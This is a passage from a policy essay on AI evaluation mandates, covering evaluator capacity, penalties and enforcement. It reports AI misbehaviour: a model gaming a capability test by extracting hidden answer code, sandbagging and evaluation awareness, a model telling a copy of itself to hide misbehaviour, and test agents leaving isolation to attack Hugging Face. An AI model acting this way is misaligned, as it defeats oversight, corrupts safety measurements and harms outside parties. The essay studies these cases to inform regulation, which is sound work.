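Weaver also lists reasons why the people a policy targets may not respond as its designers expected. He thinks weak incentives are probably the most important. Even good incentives can fail if nobody monitors compliance. People may also lack information or resources, or be hostile to the government or the programme. Each of these problems calls for a different remedy.

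A larger fine could outweigh what a frontier developer loses by waiting to deploy, but it would do little about weak monitoring unless the regulator also became more likely to find violations.

Lack of information is a more serious problem in AI than in most regulated industries, because developers may not know what their own models can do. A company can sincerely report that a model lacks a dangerous ability and still be wrong. Better tests would help, while a larger fine might only encourage the company to word its statements more cautiously. Lack of resources is a different problem. OpenAI and Google can probably afford an evaluation, but even a rich company may have to wait if there are too few qualified outside evaluators. A smaller developer could face both a lack of money and a shortage of evaluators.

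Compliance also depends on attitudes, since a company that thinks a test is pointless may do only what the rule strictly requires. Weaver adds that people tend to do what others do. He is writing about individuals, but his point is consistent with the race experiment in which participants were more likely to take unsafe actions after an opponent had done so. A regulator might therefore gain a good deal by getting the leading developers to comply early and publicly.

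### The problem of a checklist without weights

Implementation scholars have identified many things that can go wrong, but have had much less success determining how much each one matters. Najam found considerable agreement about the important variables, yet concluded that the field was nowhere near a widely accepted causal theory that could predict results or guide governments. Sabatier himself called the six conditions a "useful checklist" and acknowledged that their relative importance varied by case.

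The theory gives no weights to its 16 variables, which is a serious problem for anyone rating an AI mandate. The outlook is good if the small target group matters most, but poor if technical difficulty does. The theory also doesn't specify whether a strength in one area can offset a weakness in another. Sabatier and Mazmanian originally described their conditions as "sufficient and generally necessary", which implies that a mandate missing even one should usually fail, but their experience with clear objectives showed that this was too strict. With so many unweighted variables, an analyst can also explain almost any result afterwards by choosing the ones that fit it.

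Lane raises a more basic objection about what it means for a policy to succeed. Officials must use the intended means, the intended result must follow, and the means must have caused the result. Suppose every developer tests its models in 2027 and no model causes a catastrophe. The first two requirements would be met, but there might have been no catastrophe without the tests either. Because catastrophes are rare, a mandate could run for years without providing good evidence about whether the tests prevented any. Legislators can learn sooner from intermediate results, such as how often an evaluation finds a danger that the developer had missed and how often the developer then changes its plans.

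A checklist is more useful for deciding what to investigate before a law passes. Weaver proposes that an independent body, such as an auditor-general's office, identify the tasks a proposed law would create, compare them with a list of common problems, and gather detailed evidence on the greatest risks. It would then publish those risks with options for addressing them, but would not recommend accepting or rejecting the law. For an evaluation mandate, the body could ask evaluators how long their tests take and how many models they could test at once, then compare the answers with developers' release schedules.

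## Can the required evaluations be done in time and trusted?

Evaluators can find serious dangers in a model, as OpenAI's experts did when Astra broke into a hardened browser. They are much less able to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability or will behave well outside a test. The American government also has too few evaluators to examine every frontier model thoroughly before release. More money would ease the shortage fairly quickly, but nobody knows how long it will take to develop reliable tests for risks such as loss of control.

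### One model, three results

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. METR's measure, the "50% time horizon", is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The test has over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*).

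GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated when METR tested it. In one task it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up, and the result depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Against a 40-hour threshold |
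|---|---|---|---|
| **As failure (its standard method)** | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Below |
| **Discards those attempts** | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Above |
| **As success** | Over 270 hours | None given | Above |

Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon of more than 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be exempt under METR's standard method but covered under either of the other two, even though the model and its answers would be the same. The first two confidence intervals are also so wide that chance could determine whether the law applied. Because the longest tasks take a person about a day, any estimate near 40 hours would be an extrapolation.

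Legislators could write the scoring method into the law, but each method has a flaw. If cheating counts as failure, a model that cheats more gets a lower score, so a developer could stay under the threshold by leaving the cheating uncorrected. If cheating counts as success, a model that finds the answer key gets credit for nearly seven weeks of skilled work. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

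METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and that it did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. This is a reasonable way to judge a model, but a court would probably want firmer evidence before upholding a fine, especially since some of METR's evidence came from the company being tested.

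Other tests have similar weaknesses. NIST (2026) reports that CAISI has published research on how AI agents cheat in standard evaluations. CAISI has also found that security benchmarks often overestimate how well a model resists attackers who adapt, so it built a system that keeps improving its attacks. A model that refuses a fixed set of jailbreaks may still comply when someone keeps trying new ones. CAISI's guidelines on making automated evaluations valid and reproducible were still a draft in March 2026.

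Agents are harder to score than models that only answer questions. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher quoted in the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), gives the example of an agent that books a flight. An evaluator who checks only whether the agent booked the right flight may miss a serious mistake it made along the way. The evaluator has to examine every step, which takes much longer.

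### When a model detects the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. It may notice clues such as an unusually tidy task, an invented company or a password left in plain view. This matters because the model may then behave differently from how it would in real use. In a behaviour test, it might follow rules that it would otherwise break. It might also do worse than it can in a capability test, which researchers call sandbagging. Neither requires a human-like motive, since training that rewards good behaviour in test-like settings could teach a model to behave well mainly in those settings.

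METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol and reasoning about the evaluation environment. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. These findings do not show that the model behaved well because it noticed it was being tested. It cheated fairly openly in METR's tests.

METR found this openness somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI's monitoring could catch cheating and concealment, it would probably also catch more dangerous behaviour. METR would worry more about a future model that showed far fewer of these faults, because the model might have learned to avoid detection.

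This makes a good result hard to interpret. Astra never pursued the honeypot in OpenAI's tests, unlike GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra may be better behaved or better at recognising a honeypot, and we can't tell which from the results. A regulator who treated these results as proof of safety could reward the more deceptive model.

To tell the difference, evaluators would need to know how the developer trained the model and how it behaves when staff use it for ordinary work. METR says a traditional pre-deployment evaluation cannot provide this information, which requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. More time with the finished model would therefore not solve the problem.

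Evaluation awareness matters less when a test finds a dangerous capability. If a model breaks into a browser during a test, it has that ability whether or not it detected the test. A mandate can therefore rely more on evaluations that find a dangerous capability than on those that find none.

### Can outsiders trust the evaluator?

Even a sound test is of limited use to the public if the evaluator can't report it freely. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood the review to be a check for confidential information and says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI could legally block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

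A government evaluator doesn't need the developer's permission to publish, but it may need permission from politicians. In June 2026, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) published a letter to two senior White House officials about reports that the government had directed CAISI to stop publishing its findings. By November, CAISI had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press. Two unnamed former officials also told the news agency that the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings that the industry dislikes, while others think closer contact with the president could bring CAISI more influence and money.

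CAISI's influence has been limited so far. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that CAISI seems to have tested one model days before it went offline, but that the results had little apparent effect on the decision to take it offline. It also says CAISI is widely thought to have some of the best technical staff in Washington, so the evaluators' skill was probably not the problem.

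### How much testing can governments do?

CAISI has a small budget and no permanent head. The Associated Press puts the budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, gets. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million because it counts part of a temporary loan from another federal fund. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The government has since renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

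NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, asked Congress for another $16 million for fiscal year 2027, on top of a base of $11 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives a slightly higher total of $28 million. The request also includes 34 more positions, compared with 93 for all of NIST's work on AI in 2026. Giving CAISI more resources has some support in the White House, whose science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House hearing in January that it "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

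IFP estimates that a limited centre that runs its core tests on new models would cost $26 million a year, and a fully equipped one $84 million. About $14 million of the $84 million would go on running evaluations and monitoring the field, enough for 39 technical staff at IFP's average cost of $350,000 each. NIST's request would pay new evaluation scientists between about $144,000 and $169,000 a year, which is below the salary IFP assumes and probably far below what a frontier developer would offer.

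Staff are the main constraint because much of the work is hard to automate. IFP points out that evaluators have to elicit a model's best performance and may also have to read hundreds of pages of its written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly, found the answer by chance or failed because the question was flawed. Khan agrees that expert staff and secure facilities for classified work cost more than computing power.

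NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. That is perhaps 16 a year since the government set up the centre in 2023, though the count doesn't show how thorough each evaluation was. With extra funding, NIST planned to publish eight evaluation reports in fiscal year 2027, rising to 12 a year by 2029. Without it, NIST expected to publish four or five a year. It made these plans before CAISI stopped publishing.

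The European Commission can appoint independent experts, so the EU's AI Office does not have to hire every specialist itself. But if Europe, Britain and several American states all called on outside experts in the same month, they would compete for the same few people.

### Why three teams may not be enough

Suppose developers release 30 frontier models a year and each evaluation takes one team four weeks. The evaluator needs 120 team-weeks a year. Two teams provide 104, enough for 26 models, so the backlog grows by four models a year. Three teams can evaluate 39 models, which seems like plenty.

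Averages are misleading here because releases come in clusters. *AI #195*, a November 2026 issue of Zvi's weekly newsletter, listed five new models: Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol from OpenAI, and Hydrogen and Neon from Google. If all five had reached an evaluator on the same day and it had three free teams, three evaluations would have been finished after four weeks and the other two after eight.

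The table shows how the number of teams affects delays. The average wait comes from a standard approximation in queueing theory, assuming that models arrive at random times through the year.

| Teams | Models a year | Capacity used by 30 models | Average wait before testing starts | Time to finish five models that arrive together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 26 | 115% | Keeps growing | 12 weeks |
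| **3** | 39 | 77% | Nearly 2 weeks | 8 weeks |
| **4** | 52 | 58% | 2 to 3 days | 8 weeks |
| **5** | 65 | 46% | Less than a day | 4 weeks |

With three teams, a model waits nearly two weeks on average before a four-week evaluation begins. A fourth team almost eliminates the usual wait, but five models that arrive together still take eight weeks to evaluate. A fifth team removes that delay too, but the teams then spend more than half their time without a model to evaluate. If a legislature funds an evaluator for the average workload, evaluations will therefore be delayed at the busiest times, when developers are probably racing hardest.

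The example optimistically assumes that every team can test every model. In practice, a cyberattack specialist can't take over a biology test, so a queue can form for one kind of expert while others are free. On the other hand, many releases are modest updates that may not need a full evaluation, and teams can spend quiet periods building new tests.

Under a release gate, a shortage of evaluators delays the model's release unless the law sets a review deadline after which the model can be released anyway. OpenAI's federal blueprint includes such a deadline, and Khan objects that its testing requirement would be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded.

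### The Hugging Face attack and the limits of a release trigger

A queue delays only the public release. The developer still has the model, and its staff may be using and testing it in the meantime. The attack on Hugging Face shows that this period can be dangerous too.

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cyber evaluation with about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated. METR's investigation, published in August, found that the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face's systems that ran from 11 to 13 July. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, so the attack resembles the cheating that had spoiled METR's own measurements a month earlier, except that the victim was a real company. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found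 on 20 July, according to its technical report, that its own agents were probably responsible.

Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that, according to the state, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack because it did not meet the law's reporting threshold. The law counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and a break-in at a software company usually causes neither. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, said Governor Newsom made a mistake by vetoing Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, and signing a narrower one.

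SB 53's rules on internal use are still somewhat relevant to the attack, and California has since sued OpenAI under other laws. But containing an incident requires noticing it quickly, and a summary every three months is too slow for an attack that lasts three days.

A mandate triggered only by release would have missed more than SB 53 did. OpenAI could have complied by evaluating its finished model months later, after the agents had caused the damage. Such a mandate would also miss a dangerous model that a developer uses internally and never releases.

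More mandatory testing could increase this risk. NIST says developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. Each required evaluation means one more time that someone runs an unprotected model, possibly with hacking tools and a difficult target. The benefits may well justify this, but a rule that requires such tests should also require that they be run securely.

Release makes sense as one trigger for evaluation because a regulator can see when it happens and because it exposes far more people to the model. A trigger based on training or internal use is harder to enforce because only the developer knows when it has been reached. Still, few people, even among developers, defend relying on release alone. OpenAI's blueprint, published a month before the attack, says evaluations tied to deployment "may not provide governments with sufficient visibility". It proposes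 periodic outside assessments that cover powerful models in internal use.

But the blueprint has its own gap. It would require companies to report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models", so a developer could argue that an attack by agents still in testing did not have to be reported. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California will have to make sure that developers report enough information about serious incidents. In October 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published technical guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate their models, as Daws (2026) reports in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*.

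### Is it too early for a mandate?

Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, argues that a legislature could enact a mandate before anyone can carry it out. She analyzes OpenAI's blueprint, which would require evaluations for cyberattack, weapons, loss of control and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up its own development. She says none of these has an agreed evaluation method, and the last two have no accepted measurement. The blueprint also relies on certified outside assessors, and few exist yet.

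Definitions can also take years. Khan cites the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which Congress passed in 2022 to make operators of essential services report serious cyber incidents. Four years later, the government had still not settled which incidents companies must report. The terms "critical safety incident" and "severe risk" could cause similar arguments in AI, and a developer can't reliably comply with a duty if nobody has defined when it applies.

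Khan's main concern is that Congress could override state laws in a day, while building the tests and the institutions to run them would take years. In the meantime, developers would be free of SB 53 without being subject to a working federal system. The blueprint partly accounts for this by delaying mandatory evaluation until CAISI has enough expertise and capacity. But it doesn't clearly delay the override of state laws too, so the danger remains.

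Supporters of an early mandate can reply that good tests will come sooner if the law creates demand for them, since a company has little reason to build an expensive evaluation that nobody has to use. They can add that regulators would learn from the required reports which tests fail. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues make a similar case for SB 53 as a source of evidence for later laws.

Some evidence suggests that official demand helps. In October 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions that have both harmless and dangerous uses. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that DualChem was the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with the government centre. Scale ran it on about 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered a question even when they had identified it as potentially dangerous. Scale kept the data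 private because models can learn the answers to widely distributed tests.

But DualChem came from a voluntary partnership, which shows that governments can encourage better tests without a mandate. It also appeared about 20 months after the partnership was announced, and developers released several generations of models in that time. Chemistry is also one of the easier subjects to test, because experts can judge whether an answer is right. IFP thinks evaluations can run for many years before they need major updates. That seems optimistic for tests of capability, because OpenAI had to supplement ExploitBench with newer flaws to test Astra.

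Demand for evaluations can also produce the wrong tests. Developers that must pass an evaluation will prefer one that is cheap, quick and easy to pass, and evaluators who depend on their fees may supply it. Khan points out that whoever defines the benchmark for recursive self-improvement will define what counts as dangerous. A mandate is therefore more likely to improve testing if a public body has the expertise to recognise weak tests and the power to reject them.

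The argument that mandates are premature is strongest against a law that makes release depend on a model's score on tests for loss of control or self-improvement, and much weaker against a duty to test for cyberattack and weapons capabilities and disclose the methods and results. Those tests are imperfect, but developers already run them, and the dangers they revealed led OpenAI to restrict who could use Astra.

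## Are the penalties large enough to change a release decision?

The fines in the American state laws are tiny compared with what a major new model earns. The EU's fines could outweigh those earnings if developers think they have a reasonable chance of having to pay. A law with weak penalties can still work, because companies also obey rules for reasons other than fines, but its success then depends on things the legislature doesn't control.

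### The deterrence condition

Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that people break the law when they expect to gain more from doing so than from using their time and resources in another way. Heyes (2000), in *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, gives the version for companies: a firm that cares only about money complies if the cost of complying is no greater than the chance of a penalty multiplied by its size. A fine will therefore persuade such a developer to wait for an evaluation if:

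chance of a sanction × size of the sanction > gain from not waiting

Suppose a developer earns revenue at a rate of $70 billion a year and a new model would add 5%, or $3.5 billion a year. If an evaluation delays the release by two weeks, the developer loses about $134 million in revenue. The table shows how likely a sanction would have to be to outweigh the gain from skipping the evaluation, and how that likelihood changes with the assumptions. All the inputs are assumed, including the $20 billion turnover used to calculate the fine. The turnover is lower than the current revenue rate because the EU bases its fines on the previous financial year, when a fast-growing company may have earned much less.

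| Assumptions | Gain from not waiting | One fine of $1 million | $1 million a day for 180 days | 3% of $20 billion turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Two-week delay** | $134 million | Too small even if certain | 75% | 22% |
| **One-week delay** | $67 million | Too small even if certain | 37% | 11% |
| **Four-week delay** | $268 million | Too small even if certain | Too small even if certain | 45% |
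| **Two-week delay, but customers postpone half their purchases and half the remaining revenue is profit** | $34 million | Too small even if certain | 19% | 6% |

The last row is probably more realistic than the first. A developer's profit is smaller than its revenue, because running a model for customers takes a lot of computing power, and many customers would wait two weeks rather than switch to a rival. But a developer in a close race might lose more than two weeks of sales if a competitor released first.

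A single fine of $1 million, California's maximum per violation, is too small to change the decision in any row. In the first row, the model earns about $9.6 million a day, so a company certain to be fined would still lose more by delaying release for longer than two and a half hours. The Attorney General would have to prove at least 135 separate violations to cancel the gain from a two-week head start. New York's higher fines for repeat violations would reduce that number to 46.

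The daily fine that the FRONTIER Act would introduce is also weaker than it looks, because it reaches $180 million only if the violation lasts for 180 days. If the developer released the model immediately and the fine stopped when it finished the evaluation two weeks later, the developer would pay $14 million and keep the $134 million. But a daily fine does give a developer that has already released its model some reason to finish testing it, which a flat fine does not. Heyes explains that once a firm has decided to break a rule, how badly it does so depends on how much the penalty rises with the violation.

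Legislators could also base the fine on the harm rather than the developer's gain. The economists Polinsky and Shavell conclude that the best fine equals the harm, increased to allow for violators who escape detection, plus the cost of imposing the fine. Suppose skipping an evaluation creates a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster costing $100 billion, so the expected harm is $100 million. If the regulator catches a quarter of violators, the fine should be about $400 million. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 100, the fine should be $4 billion. Nobody can currently estimate that chance well enough to choose between these figures.

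Legislators can't rely on very large fines to make up for weak detection. Heyes notes that laws often cap penalties, and that a severe fine imposed on a few unlucky firms can seem arbitrary. A regulator also can't collect more than a company has. Some evidence suggests that large American companies protect the parent company by putting environmentally risky activities into subsidiaries with few assets. A start-up with a powerful model and little money would also be unable to pay a large fine, even if it had done nothing to shield its assets.

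### Why do companies comply when fines are low?

The deterrence condition implies that companies will often break environmental rules, but they seem to comply more than it predicts. This is known as Harrington's paradox, after the economist Winston Harrington. As *Regulatory Dealing* describes it, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rarely pursues the violations it observes, and the expected penalty is small compared with the cost of complying, yet firms still comply much of the time. Frontier developers in California seem to behave similarly. The largest ones usually publish a framework and a report even though the fine for not doing so is trivial to them.

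Harrington's own explanation, from 1988, is that a violation affects how the regulator treats a firm later. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) gives a numerical example. The regulator puts firms into two groups. It rarely inspects the good group, but moves any violator it finds there into a bad group with more inspections and higher fines. A firm leaves the bad group only if an inspector finds it complying, and even then only with some probability.

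In one of the paper's cases, a firm in the bad group lowers its total expected cost by complying, even though complying costs 200 and the expected fine for violating is only 150 per period (a 50% chance of inspection and a fine of 300). This is because a firm that passes an inspection has a 90% chance of returning to the good group, where the expected fine is only 10. Under the paper's formulas, a firm that starts in the bad group and complies whenever it is there has a total expected cost of about 877, compared with 1,500 for a firm that never complies.

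Cason and Gangadharan tested this on 114 students. The best strategy was to always comply in the bad group and never comply in the good one. The students complied 63% of the time in the bad group and 11% in the good one, so they responded to the incentive, but less than the theory predicts.

A regulator with small fines could use this approach by closely examining every release from a developer that had broken a rule. Developers would have reason to avoid these examinations if they took up staff time or delayed releases. However, firms in Harrington's good group often violate until someone catches them. That may be tolerable for minor pollution, but a developer's first violation could involve a very dangerous model. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, adds that Harrington's results depend heavily on the assumption that firms are identical and their compliance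 costs are known. Frontier developers differ widely, and a regulator can only guess what a delay costs each one.

*Regulatory Dealing* offers another explanation, in which an agency tolerates violations in some areas in return for better compliance in others. For example, the European Commission might overlook a late report from a developer that gives outside evaluators unusually good access.

Compliance may also be lower than it appears. Heyes warns that agencies usually count a firm as compliant unless they have shown otherwise. In 1979, the General Accounting Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, estimated that only 3% of the sites listed as fully compliant with air pollution limits actually were.

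### Different companies, different reasons

Robert Kagan and John Scholz described in 1984 three kinds of firm that break rules for different reasons. Amoral calculators break a rule when doing so is profitable. Political citizens generally respect the law but resist rules they consider unreasonable. Organisationally incompetent firms intend to comply but fail because of poor management.

Fines work best on firms that weigh the penalty against the gain from breaking a rule. A firm that breaks a rule because it thinks the rule is unreasonable may respond better to an explanation or a change in the rule, and an incompetent firm needs better systems. One AI developer can behave in all three ways. It might release a model early to beat a rival, refuse an outside test that its staff consider pointless, and fail to notice that its agents have left a test environment. Anthropic's misconfigured tests,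 which the company discovered months later, look most like incompetence. A larger fine might have led Anthropic to check its records sooner, but the company could not have deliberately avoided violations it didn't know about.

Reputation matters too. *Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) draws on interviews with executives whose companies had faced public allegations of wrongdoing. Few of the companies had suffered much financial damage, but the executives still cared deeply about their own and their company's reputation. Braithwaite's research on nursing homes found that managers often took costly steps to comply with the law even where the authorities never prosecuted anyone. Some said they complied because it was the law or because they agreed that the change would help residents.

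A small fine can have a large effect if customers care about the violation. Suppose the developer in the example also loses 1% of a year's revenue, or $700 million, when a court finds against it. The total sanction rises from $1 million to $701 million, and in the first row of the table, a 19% chance of such a finding would be enough to deter the developer. A skipped evaluation could also help people harmed by the model win damages, and might persuade safety staff to leave for a rival. These pressures vary a great deal, and a developer with loyal customers and a reputation for taking risks may lose little from more bad publicity.

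Evidence also suggests that social pressure cannot replace legal duties. *Building Better Compliance* (Coglianese, 2022) discusses a study of companies' environmental performance in several countries. The largest improvements, including cuts of 80 to 90% in some discharges, came from regulation rather than pressure from communities and activists.

Regulators often quote a rule of thumb that 20% of firms will always comply, 5% will try to evade the law, and 75% will comply if they expect the authorities to punish the evaders. An article from the Cato Institute traces it to an American official's impressions of motorists during the Second World War, when the government banned driving for pleasure, so the rule is not a reliable guide to how many AI developers would comply willingly.

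### The enforcement pyramid

If firms have different motives, a regulator needs more than one response. Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* proposes an enforcement pyramid, in which the regulator starts with persuasion and moves to tougher sanctions only if the firm doesn't cooperate. Once the firm complies, the regulator becomes lenient again. The table gives Braithwaite's example and a possible version for frontier models.

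| Step | Braithwaite's example | Possible version for a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Persuasion | The regulator discusses a missing test with the developer |
| **2** | Warning letter | The regulator sends a formal notice with a deadline |
| **3** | Civil penalty | The developer pays a fine |
| **4** | Criminal penalty | A prosecutor charges those who knowingly lied about the test, if the law allows it |
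| **5** | Plant closure or suspended licence | The developer must withdraw the model until it completes the test |
| **6** | Revoked licence | The developer may not release any further frontier models |

Ayres and Braithwaite give several reasons for starting with persuasion. Persuasion is cheap, while a regulator that always punishes first may spend more time in court than on inspections. Responsible managers may resent being treated like criminals and stop making an effort. Frequent punishment can also encourage firms to look for loopholes, which the government closes with more detailed rules. Braithwaite thinks persuasion is especially important where technology changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up, and AI evaluation is clearly such a case.

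Ayres and Braithwaite argue that a regulator with a very severe final sanction will rarely need it, because firms will cooperate at an earlier step. But the regulator also needs milder sanctions. Braithwaite gives the example of an agency whose only real power is to take a television station off the air. Stations have little reason to believe that threat, because carrying it out would be so drastic. An AI regulator that could only ban a developer's most popular model would have the same problem.

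The EU has most of the steps needed to escalate enforcement, from informal talks and requests for information to fines and the withdrawal of a model. California's SB 53 provides little that is more severe than a small civil penalty. The state doesn't license developers, so it has no licence to revoke, although a court can order a company to change its practices under other state laws.

For a frontier developer, the most useful top penalty is probably a temporary suspension of the model. Unlike a fixed fine, a suspension costs more when the model earns more. If a developer gains two weeks of sales by releasing early, a 30-day suspension outweighs the gain if it has at least a 47% chance of happening. For a 90-day suspension, the figure falls to 16%. These percentages don't depend on the model's daily revenue, so the regulator doesn't have to estimate it. However, a suspension would also hurt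 customers who depend on the model, and it would have little effect on an open-weight model.

The evidence for the pyramid is limited. A study of 96 Australian regulators found a group, including the Reserve Bank, that had enormous powers and almost never used them. Braithwaite acknowledges that the data could not show whether these agencies achieved better results than others. The pyramid also assumes that the regulator has time to try milder measures first. If a developer has already released a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, the regulator should start with suspension.

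### How would a regulator find out?

To sanction a developer for skipping a test, a regulator must discover the violation, bring a case and win it. If the regulator has a 60% chance of succeeding at each step, the overall chance of a sanction is 21.6%. The $600 million fine then has an expected value of about $130 million, slightly too low to deter a developer that gains $134 million.

In the deterrence condition, doubling the chance of a sanction has the same effect as doubling its size. Becker reports that people with judicial experience generally think the chance has more influence, though he found no prominent theory that explained why. If they are right, better detection would deter companies more than larger fines would.

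Employees are the most likely to know that a developer skipped or shortened a test. SB 53 protects some of them if they report a violation, but they may still risk their careers in a small industry. *Private Versus Public Enforcement of Fines* (Polinsky, 1979) examines giving the fine to the private party who discovers and reports a violation. A tenth of a $600 million fine would be $60 million, enough to outweigh the career risk for most people. California's maximum fine would yield only $100,000 at the same rate, which is unlikely to compensate a well-paid researcher for losing a job. But large rewards might encourage weak accusations or persuade an employee to wait for a violation to become serious.

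Outside researchers can easily find gaps and contradictions in published documents, as the Midas Project did with OpenAI's. Finding a badly run test or an unpublished result requires access to the original records, including the model version, the instructions the model received, how long it had and what it did. Anthropic's review of its evaluation runs shows that such records can reveal problems long afterwards. A regulator could ask for these records after a release without delaying it.

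Inspections can also encourage firms to hide violations. Heyes describes companies that set up harmless "sanitized areas" in their plants to make inspectors less likely to find the illegal part. An AI developer might keep excellent records of the tests it expects a regulator to examine and poor records of everything else. In Heyes's model, more frequent inspections give firms more reason to hide violations, while more thorough ones encourage them to use methods that are easier to inspect. On this reasoning, one detailed examination of a major release would be more useful than several quick checks of a developer's paperwork.

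### Have fines changed what companies do?

The best evidence covers corporations in general, so it applies only indirectly to large technology companies. Coglianese discusses a study by Dorothy Lund and Natasha Sarin, who estimated corporate crime in the United States using consumer complaints, whistleblower reports and banks' suspicious-activity reports. Fines had risen since the early 2000s while the number of cases had fallen, and the estimates showed no matching improvement in compliance. Among nearly 275 prosecuted companies they also examined, repeat offenders tended to be larger, and their fines were smaller relative to their assets or revenue.

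This fits the deterrence condition, since a fine that would hurt a small company may barely affect a large one. But it doesn't prove that higher fines fail to deter, because a drop in the number of cases may have offset the larger fines, and prosecutors may simply find more violations at larger companies.

Fines on one company may not influence others much either. Researchers asked managers about an EPA enforcement case in their state and industry, and only about 40% had heard of it. Those who knew most about such cases were no more likely to say they had improved their compliance. However, there are so few frontier AI developers that every one would hear about a large fine against a rival.

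Siemens, a German engineering and technology company, paid about $1.6 billion to American and German authorities after a bribery scandal and accepted four years of outside supervision. *Testing Compliance* (Garrett and Mitchell, 2020) reports that observers at the time considered the supervision successful. The US Justice Department later opposed publishing the supervisors' reports, and a judge agreed that much of them was exempt from release. Outsiders therefore have a hard time telling how much Siemens changed, or whether the payments or the supervision caused any change.

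Some technology companies treat legal risk as part of their business plan. The Cato Institute article mentions claims that Uber in its early years, and some cryptocurrency companies more recently, built their strategies around testing or breaking legal limits. A company that expects to become too popular to shut down may accept fines in order to grow quickly. A frontier developer could reason the same way if it thought a few weeks' lead would give it a lasting advantage.

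### Could heavy penalties discourage honest testing?

A larger fine gives a developer more reason to run a required test, but it may also make the developer afraid of what the test will show. Garrett and Mitchell call a similar problem the "compliance trap". A company that carefully checks whether its compliance programme works may create evidence that regulators, journalists or people suing it can use against it, so it may be rational not to check. Garrett and Mitchell found that almost all of the 100 largest American companies publicly described extensive compliance programmes, but few disclosed any systematic effort to test whether they worked.

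AI evaluation is particularly vulnerable to heavy liability for knowing about a danger, because developers largely control how hard they look for one. OpenAI built a second hacking test for Astra, but a developer that feared such liability might not have. It might also score results in the most favourable way, or ask its lawyers to review every sentence its evaluators write.

A larger fine also gives companies more reason to spend money on avoiding it. Heyes reviews models in which companies can either comply better or hire lawyers to reduce what they pay. In some of these, higher fines or stricter standards lead to worse behaviour. In one model of illegal waste dumping, making legal disposal cheaper always reduces dumping, while raising the fine may increase it. Similarly, in the example, halving the evaluation from two weeks to one deters non-compliance as much as doubling the fine, without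 giving the developer more reason to fight the penalty.

These objections apply mainly to penalties for what a test reveals. A legislature can instead punish developers that skip a test, conceal its result or lie about it, and let them report a dangerous result without a fine. Developers would still have some reason to avoid finding a dangerous result, because it could delay the release or help people who later sue them.

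Legislators can also reduce the penalty for developers that report their own violations. Suppose a developer has gained $134 million by releasing a model without a required test and faces a 25% chance of a $600 million fine, which makes its expected fine $150 million. If the regulator fines developers that come forward a fixed $140 million, reporting is cheaper than staying silent, but the developer still loses money by breaking the rule. If the chance of detection were only 10%, the expected fine would be $60 million. No reduced fine would then work, because one low enough to encourage reporting would let the developer keep most of its gain.

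Garrett and Mitchell propose requiring companies to report how they test their compliance programmes. The underlying data would be privileged, and nobody could use the required reports in litigation. Similar protections might make AI developers more willing to run difficult tests and share the results with a regulator. Watchdog groups object that such protections let companies hide wrongdoing. This objection is serious for frontier models, because the protected data could include the best evidence that a developer knew about a danger before releasing the model.

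## When does predictable noncompliance point to the rule itself?

A developer that releases a model before finishing its evaluation could usually have waited, but chose not to because waiting costs money and a rival might release first. Anyone who knew these incentives could have predicted the early release. Whether predictable noncompliance makes a rule bad depends partly on whether developers are unable to comply or unwilling to.

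### Cannot and will not

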